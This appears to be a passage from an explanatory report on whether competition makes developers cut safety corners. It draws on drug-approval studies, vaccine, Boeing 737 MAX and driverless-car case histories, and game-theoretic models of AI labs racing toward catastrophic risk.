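Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. But the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and cause more trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this problem but acknowledge that matching can't eliminate it. Other researchers, including FDA staff, have questioned how robust the earlier findings on these deadlines are.

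*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines whether regulators rush drug approvals even when no law sets a deadline. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued almost 19 percent of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before local holidays. Only US regulators approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and only Asian regulators approved more before Lunar New Year. Differences in the drugs themselves are therefore unlikely to explain the surges, which suggest that officials were trying to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of a month or year.

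In both the US and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, although the US estimate is only weakly significant with controls for disease and year. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies had timed risky applications to fall due in December, and December drugs were no more novel than others.

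From these figures, they calculated that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. Regulators in the US and EU approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 adverse reports, so 20 percent more per drug adds roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death, which gives the figure of 1,400. Their less conservative assumptions give up to 9,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and many patients who die while taking a drug die of something else. The calculation also leaves out any patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

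These two studies test whether speed makes work less safe, but they don't examine rivalry between firms. The FDA has no competitor in approving American drugs, and the pressure to work quickly came from Congress in one case and from the calendar in the other.

The trouble in these studies seems to come from having to finish by a fixed date, whether or not the work is ready, rather than from short reviews. A drug approved in the sixth month has had a longer review than one approved in the fourth, and Cohen and colleagues found nothing unusual about the total length of December reviews. A company that promises to launch before a rival's announced date could face the same problem, even after years of development.

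### Faster drugs with the regulator's help

Drug development can also speed up without a rush at the end. In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and show early signs of a substantial improvement on existing treatments. Senior FDA staff give companies developing these drugs intensive advice on how to design their trials and what evidence they will need, but the legal standard for approval stays the same.

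Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), one of whom works at the FDA, asked in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* whether breakthrough drugs reached patients sooner without becoming less safe. These drugs differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead matched 60 of them with similar drugs from before the programme existed, and did the same for drugs without the designation. They then checked whether development times had changed more for the breakthrough group.

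The designation shortened late-stage development by 23 percent, or about a year out of four. The FDA's review time did not change, as one would expect, since the programme mainly affects the trials that come before review. An older programme with many of the same benefits, but without the intensive advice, showed no similar gain. Companies with less experience of bringing drugs to market saved the most time in the final phase of trials.

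Breakthrough drugs generated more adverse reports in total, but more people were taking them, and Chandra and colleagues detected no increase in reports per user. This is reassuring about large, immediate harms. However, they followed each drug for only two to six months after approval, which is too short to catch harms that develop slowly. They could also rule out only increases of more than 20 percent, so they could have missed one nearly as large as the roughly 20 percent excess that Cohen and colleagues found in December drugs.

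Some of the time saved also came from simpler trials. For drugs with the designation, companies were 16 percentage points less likely to randomly assign patients to treatments in late-stage trials, and 45 points less likely to run double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Both precautions guard against mistaking chance or hope for a real effect. Chandra and colleagues point out that they aren't always necessary or ethical, for example when a drug shrinks tumours that would almost never shrink untreated. Still, doctors may know less about how well the approved drugs work, even if the drugs are just as safe.

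Like the two studies on deadlines, this one tests whether speed reduces safety, not whether rivals cause the speed or the loss of safety. Its mixed result makes sense if the effect of speed depends on how the time is saved. Expert advice that helps a company avoid a badly planned trial saves time without any loss to patients, but dropping a comparison group may leave them with less knowledge about the treatment.

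### Rivals who fix security flaws sooner

In software security, speed often makes users safer. Once attackers know about a flaw, users are exposed until the vendor releases a patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested whether competition makes products safer by examining whether vendors released patches sooner when more of them had the same flaw in their products.

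Software vendors fixed a flaw faster when rivals in the same market had it too, as one would expect if customers compare how quickly companies fix things. They also responded to vendors in other markets, with whom they weren't competing for customers, probably because one company's patch draws attention to the flaw and puts everyone else's users in more danger. Some of the extra speed therefore came from a shared threat rather than from competition for customers.

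The study supports the claim that rivals make developers faster, but here the speed improved protection, contrary to the usual argument about races. This benefit depends on customers or attackers noticing a delay. The study also measures only how soon a patch arrived, and a hasty patch could still fail or break something else.

Even in software, more competition doesn't always mean faster fixes. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied patches for web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. Browser makers patched flaws faster when a few firms held more of the market, although the advantage shrank when one firm became too dominant. This is compatible with the finding of Arora and colleagues, who counted the vendors that shared a particular flaw, while Jo measured how the whole market was divided. A browser maker with a large share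 has more users to lose if it leaves a flaw open, even if it has fewer rivals.

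## Case histories from vaccines, aircraft and automated driving

Case histories can help show why people hurried, which is often hard to tell from statistics. The useful questions in each case are who was competing and for what reward, which precaution somebody shortened or dropped, what investigators found, and what besides rivalry could explain the harm.

### Polio vaccine, 1955

*Vaccines Through Centuries*, a history of vaccination, describes Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin as lifelong competitors in the race for a polio vaccine. Salk killed the virus with formaldehyde, while Sabin worked on a weakened live virus and finished several years later. Their rivalry explains little about the 1955 disaster, which began at Cutter Laboratories, one of six companies licensed to make Salk's vaccine.

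The six companies were rivals too, but one that arrived a month late would have lost some sales, but hardly the whole market. In August 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the charity behind Salk's project ordered up to 27 million doses from five of them to keep them in production. The US government licensed all six on 12 April 1955, the day the results of a large and successful trial came out. Two months later, vaccine was still so scarce that officials were planning how to share it among the states.

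The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes how the safety checks changed after the trial. For the trial, the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's and the government's had all tested the vaccine. Two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own, because they contained live virus, and the charity's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks. For the commercial vaccine, officials returned to their usual practice and released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records. They completed their own cell-culture tests on about half the batches and monkey tests on only six. The trial had used vaccine from just two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, so its success was weak evidence about Cutter's product.

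On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day, and on 27 April Cutter recalled all its vaccine at the government's request. Officials then compared the number of polio cases among vaccinated schoolchildren with the number expected from the previous five years.

| Manufacturer | Children vaccinated in school clinics | Polio cases reported | Cases expected |
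|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 309,000 | 35 | 5 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 24 |
| Parke Davis | 834,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Pitman-Moore | 411,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 2 |

Wyeth's figure also looked high, but the Public Health Service thought the numbers were too small to be sure. The evidence against Cutter was much stronger. In 43 of the 55 paralysed patients with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. The final toll was 164 severely paralysed and 10 dead, including people who caught the virus from vaccinated children, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

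All the companies in the table had the same rivals and the same licensing date, yet only Cutter's vaccine clearly caused an outbreak. Rivalry may have encouraged all of them to hurry, but it can't explain the difference between them. The underlying weakness was not unique to Cutter. Investigators found that across the industry, live virus fairly often survived the time that was supposed to kill it. The government hadn't known this because companies had to submit records only for batches they wanted to sell, so a company that had thrown away a third of its batches looked the same on paper as one that had thrown away none. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book of that name, also gives several causes, including that the manufacturers did not completely understand the process for killing the virus.

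Public urgency explains the haste better than rivalry does. Officials began checking records in January 1955, three months before the trial results, so that children could have the vaccine by summer. The Public Health Service acknowledged that the unprecedented speed of the move from experiment to mass production had created problems of control. But the agency was judging its own work, and had some reason to present them as problems that only experience could have revealed. A court later held Cutter liable for the injuries without finding it negligent, according to an online history also called *The Cutter Incident*.

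The case therefore strongly suggests that speed can lower safety, but it does little to show that competition was the reason. Weak oversight seems to have mattered most, since a rule requiring companies to report failed batches would have exposed the problem however eager they were to sell. Caution also had a downside, because the government suspended vaccinations in May while it inspected the factories and tightened the tests, just before the months when polio usually spread fastest.

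### COVID-19 vaccines, 2020

Governments as well as companies raced to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. The first to finish could expect prestige and large sales, but later vaccines would also find buyers because the world needed far more doses than any one manufacturer could supply.

Russia's health ministry approved Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people. Trials of that size can reveal common side effects and show whether a vaccine provokes an immune response. To learn whether it prevents disease, researchers need a phase 3 trial, in which they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fall ill. Russia approved Sputnik V before its phase 3 trial had begun. President Vladimir Putin announced it as the first in the world, and its developers had named it after the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into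 orbit in 1957. Russia evidently wanted to be first, though it also had an epidemic to stop.

In February 2021 the developers reported interim phase 3 results from about 20,000 people, with an efficacy of 91.6 percent. Other scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data, but the vaccine seems to have worked. The early approval in August 2020 was still unsafe, because many vaccines that look promising in small trials fail in large ones, and nobody could know then whether this one would.

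Some people feared that the United States would do something similar. President Donald Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready around the 3 November election, and US law lets the FDA authorise a product in an emergency on less evidence than full approval requires. On 8 September the heads of nine companies (AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi) pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective.

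The pledge carried no penalties, and it's unclear how much the companies gave up by making it. The FDA had already told them in June that it expected large trials and an efficacy of at least 50 percent. They also shared an interest in public trust, since one bad vaccine could have put people off all the others. Still, a joint promise could reassure each company that its rivals would not apply early, and it made asking them to do so more embarrassing for any government.

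On 6 October the FDA made the requirement more exact, saying that a company seeking emergency authorisation should have followed at least half of its trial participants for two months after their last dose. This made authorisation before the election almost impossible. Pfizer's chief executive had talked of having a result by the end of October, but the company announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the two months of data. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, after a trial with about 44,000 participants, and Moderna's a week later, after a trial with about 30,000.

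The whole process took less than a year, mainly because companies overlapped steps they would normally do one after another. A company usually waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because most candidates fail. Suppose a trial and preparing a factory each take eight months, the factory costs $500 million, and the vaccine has a 60 percent chance of failing. Starting both at once saves eight months but wastes $300 million on average. A company may not want to take that gamble, but a government losing far more than that every day to an epidemic should be glad to.

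Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, took on much of this risk by paying several companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer turned down development funding but had a $1.95 billion US order that depended on the FDA authorising its vaccine. The large trials also went quickly, partly because so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the vaccine and control groups.

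Public funding thus sped up development by putting more money at risk without putting more patients at risk. Trials of this size and length still could not have detected some dangers. In April 2021 US officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of the nearly seven million people who had received it developed a rare kind of blood clot. A trial would have needed more than a million vaccinated participants to have a good chance of including even one such case.

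The companies in this race competed fiercely and moved very fast, but they kept the most important precaution. A strong regulator, public funding and a shared need for trust all encouraged them to keep it, so it's hard to say which was essential.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its European rival Airbus sell most of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to use up to 15 percent less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes Boeing's response. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on its 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for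 more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

Competition clearly changed Boeing's plans and made it move faster, but the race was not winner-take-all. American Airlines split its order between Boeing and Airbus, and by March 2017, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it.

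The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

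Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is slow and expensive for airlines. A December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines obliged Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

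Several decisions served this goal. At a 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training. Managers turned down an extra airspeed indicator that year, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond in four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing told its customers or the FAA about the test.

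In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the change. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not redo its analysis of MCAS failures for the more powerful version.

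On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The crew didn't mention this remedy in their report. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor led to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

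The committee's staff listed competition with the A320neo first among the pressures on the programme. This is the best documented of these cases because the Southwest contract lets us trace the link from a sale, through a price penalty, to a decision about safety. Boeing watched its schedule closely, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, but rivalry lowered safety largely through price rather than speed. Simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt, and it need not have delayed the aircraft at all.

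Unlike the two firms in the opening example, Boeing also seems not to have known what risk it was taking. By January 2020, Boeing put its losses from the crashes at almost $19 billion. Avoiding simulator training saved at most $400 million, so it made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such losses by less than about 2 percentage points. Boeing's managers don't seem to have made this calculation. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved the change in 2016, he didn't know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

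There are other explanations for the crashes besides competition with Airbus. Current and former employees told the committee's staff that Boeing began putting finance ahead of engineering after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing's previous new aircraft, the 787, had battery fires in 2013, and investigators found similar lapses in Boeing's safety assumptions and the FAA's oversight. The FAA also let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification on its behalf, and in a 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Airbus faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an old design, but the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. The A320 stands higher off the ground, which made the larger engines easier to fit.

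Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records, but they also wanted to change the law. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, the rules are part of the explanation, because they did not require Boeing to disclose the ten-second test.

### Uber and Cruise

Uber, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were among the companies trying to build driverless taxi services. These could be far cheaper than taxis with drivers, and an early leader might collect more driving data and win over more cities. Nobody knew whether one company would take most of the market.

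On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds were left. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so it relied on the human operator to act. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

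Uber had removed several safeguards that might have helped. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving. Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked the footage. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and left Volvo's braking system on.

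The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). None of the NTSB's findings mentions competition. Competition could still have contributed, because the NTSB's job is to establish what happened and recommend improvements, and it had no particular reason to ask why Uber wanted to test so quickly.

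Some of Uber's decisions are consistent with a race against rivals. With one operator per car instead of two, the same staff can test twice as many cars. But a company with no rivals might do the same to save on wages. States were competing too. In December 2016, after California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars, Arizona's governor publicly welcomed the company. Arizona had no process for checking whether a company's tests would be safe, and according to the NTSB it still had none 20 months after Herzberg's death.

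The Cruise crash was less clearly the result of a dropped precaution. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then hit her as well. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's software misclassified this as a side collision and began to pull over because it did not detect that she was underneath the car. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, and she survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software failed to recognise that this one was unusual. More testing might have revealed the problem, but there is no clear record that Cruise decided to skip a test.

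Cruise's account to regulators caused at least as much trouble as the crash. California officials alleged that the company had withheld information about the dragging, and suspended its permits that month. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*). In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

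The law firm's report is of little use for deciding whether rivalry mattered. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that it covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those of General Motors, which owned about 80 percent of Cruise and was the law firm's client. If General Motors had pressed Cruise to expand before Waymo did, the report would probably not show it. Waymo ran a similar service in the same city, under the same pressure to expand, and kept its permits. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis, citing growing competition as one reason, much as a follower in the patent-race models drops out when it sees no way to catch up.

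### Failures as evidence

Apart from most of the COVID-19 vaccines, these cases are well known because something went wrong. Congress doesn't ask for 600,000 pages of records about aircraft that fly safely, so nobody knows how often their makers also ignored worried engineers or cut testing hours. If this is common in successful projects too, finding it in a failed one is weaker evidence that it caused the failure.

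The presence of rivals in an accident's history doesn't show that competition contributed to the accident. Suppose that 80 out of 100 projects face strong competition and 20 don't, and that one in ten of each group ends in disaster. Eight of the ten disasters will then involve strong competition, even though competition made no difference. New technology usually comes from industries with several competing firms, so almost any accident will involve a firm that had rivals. To estimate the effect of competition, one would also need to know how many of the 90 projects that went well faced it.

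Official inquiries don't solve this problem, because investigators usually look for causes that can be fixed. They can recommend a second sensor, a second operator or a better test for live virus, but they can't recommend removing a competitor such as Airbus. They may therefore understate the role of competition, or overstate it if rivalry makes a simpler story than a series of technical mistakes.

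Case histories are better at showing how a particular decision came about. The Southwest contract shows that a sale gave Boeing a reason to avoid training, which an average over many aircraft could not have revealed. A single case can also disprove a general rule. The companies that waited for their phase 3 results in 2020 were in one of the most intense innovation races in history, so such races do not always lead developers to abandon their most important tests.

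## Models of how much safety competing AI developers give up

The two firms in the opening example could only be careful or cut corners. Real developers decide how much testing to do. The vaccine makers of 2020, for example, hurried a great deal but kept their largest trials. Researchers have therefore built models in which each AI developer can choose any level of precaution or speed, and worked out what level each one chooses in equilibrium.

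### A race between teams of unequal skill

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model, which appeared as a journal article in 2016, has four steps:

1. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
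3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

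The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a developer that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to only a tenth of the range of capability. If µ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on who skips the most precautions, and in equilibrium no developer takes any.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose also that all the teams have chosen the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning instead of a rival is worth s to it, so it gains 0.005s on average. But it wins one time in five, and its AI is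 then 1 percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.002 on average. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above 0.4, so all five teams end up at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

With two teams, each wins half the time, so the loss from lowering safety by 0.01 rises to 0.005. The gain can't exceed that, so both teams stay completely safe. Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions matter. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller.

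The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, because it prefers an almost 20 percent chance of success to its rival succeeding. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the second team would have to give up all its precautions to draw level. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. In general,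 the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities choose a level of safety that suits an average race. If they know everyone's capabilities, they take big risks when the race is close. A leader that is far ahead can't offset those risks, because it can't be more than completely safe.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. The winner is then dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. Adding teams can therefore lower the risk, an exception to the rule that more teams raise it. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Making capabilities public also lowers the risk in some races where both skill and enmity are low.

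Emery-Xu, Park and Trager developed these ideas for states racing to build a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead produces a large advantage. They also found that information can lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or more if they learn they are close.

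Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. They noted that secrecy might keep teams ignorant of each other's capabilities but could also make trust harder to build.

In each of their three cases, the lost safety doesn't change who wins, because the most capable team would also win if everyone were completely safe. But the model assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also doesn't represent the passage of time. Fudenberg and Koh call it static because teams choose once and can't watch and respond to each other.

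### Racing for something that is not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of a catastrophe ("doom" in the paper).

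They found that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A simplified example with invented numbers shows one reason. Suppose the industry spends 40 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. With two equal firms, a firm that moves one more unit from safety to speed raises its chance from 50 percent to 51.2 percent. With four equal firms, the same move raises its chance from 25 percent to 26.8 percent. The gain is about one and a half times as large with four firms because rivals account for more of the industry's spending on speed.

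The model also has a critical market size. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but in larger ones, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Let q be the chance of doom, V the value of winning if all goes well, and D what each firm loses from doom, whoever causes it. In a simple version where q is the same whoever wins:

- If the firm wins, it expects (1 − q)V − qD.
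- If a rival wins, it expects −qD.

Winning is better than losing by (1 − q)V, however large D is. Suppose q is 40 percent, V is 100 and D is 200. Winning is then worth −20 and letting a rival win −80. Two evenly matched firms that race expect −50 each. If neither raced, both would get 0 and neither would want to start. But a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. In an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda similarly explains that a firm outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

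*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to deter a race to AGI, because the same risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out. D cancels out in the simple version above for the same reason. But the risk cancels out only if a firm's own choices don't affect the chance of catastrophe. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that spends more on safety lowers that chance, so it still has a selfish reason to be careful.

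Policies that limit firms' resources, such as computing power, can increase the risk of doom. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on that risk reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety, especially when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

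A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. The paper adds that AI companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up. But its abstract claims only that these policies improve welfare in some environments. Choosing among them would require knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on the chance of doom, and people dispute that chance.

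### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan uses a model with an explicit timetable to try to measure how much of the haste in a race comes from the prize and how much comes from the hazard externality, the danger that falls on others.

In one model, three AI labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

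A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been, though the longer exposure offsets part of the gain. Gan defines the "value of a month", V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the total of the hazard rates over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

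If a lab delays alone for a month, its payoff comes later, which reduces the payoff's value by 0.25 percent, and its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which reduces it by about another 2.5 percent. The delay lowers the danger from only one of the three projects, so the lab gets a third of the benefit of a joint delay. It will therefore delay only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 0.083. A rule that delayed all three labs equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so together they would accept a delay whenever V was at least 0.0025, which is 1/33 of the threshold for a lab acting alone.

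In symbols, racing labs stop slowing down where V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, and labs under a common rule where V = r. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ, the contest strength, measures how much a head start helps. In Gan's main case, π is one half, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. The race is therefore far from winner-take-all, but the labs still go very fast:

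| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

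A lab can finish in 69 months with 0.06 percent of its computing power only because that power grows nearly 3,000-fold over that time. Companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips at that rate if they used almost none of them to improve their AI systems. They might if customers paid enough, but the model doesn't include customer revenue in the labs' payoffs. The rule that allows at most a year of delay is easier to imagine, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe at almost one half.

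In Gan's model, making all the labs do more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe much more if they also follow a common rule on speed. Without that rule, if safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs increase their capability research from 50 percent to the remaining 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. With the rule, it falls to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects that a White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

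### One careful lab, or three that publish everything

If only one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three labs. Gan finds similar fractions when one lab cuts its research to 5 or 10 percent.

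When one lab holds back, its rivals don't necessarily slow down. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But a little extra speed may now also raise its chance of winning by more than before. The first effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In Gan's main case, the two effects cancel exactly when a lab holds back only slightly, so its rivals don't respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim that a credible commitment slows rivals down, but this may therefore hold only for some prizes or for large commitments.

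Open publication works much better in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances all three labs and increases the danger from all three, so slowing down has the same balance of benefits and drawbacks for one lab as for the industry. The labs therefore choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals usually raises the risk. In their model, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions, since either could win by being slightly less careful. Learning how strong a rival is makes a team want to beat it, but under Gan's ideal version of publication, a lab can't get ahead by taking a shortcut because its rivals get every result at the same moment.

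Real publication would fall well short of the sharing in Gan's model. A delay of a few months before publication gives a lab a head start, and labs might keep their best findings secret. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign developers would use the published findings.

### How far to trust the calibration

The 18 months of racing is an assumption. Gan assumed that racing labs would devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. Gan didn't measure how much a head start helps an AI company. The other two forces alone account for a hurdle of only 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest of the 0.083.

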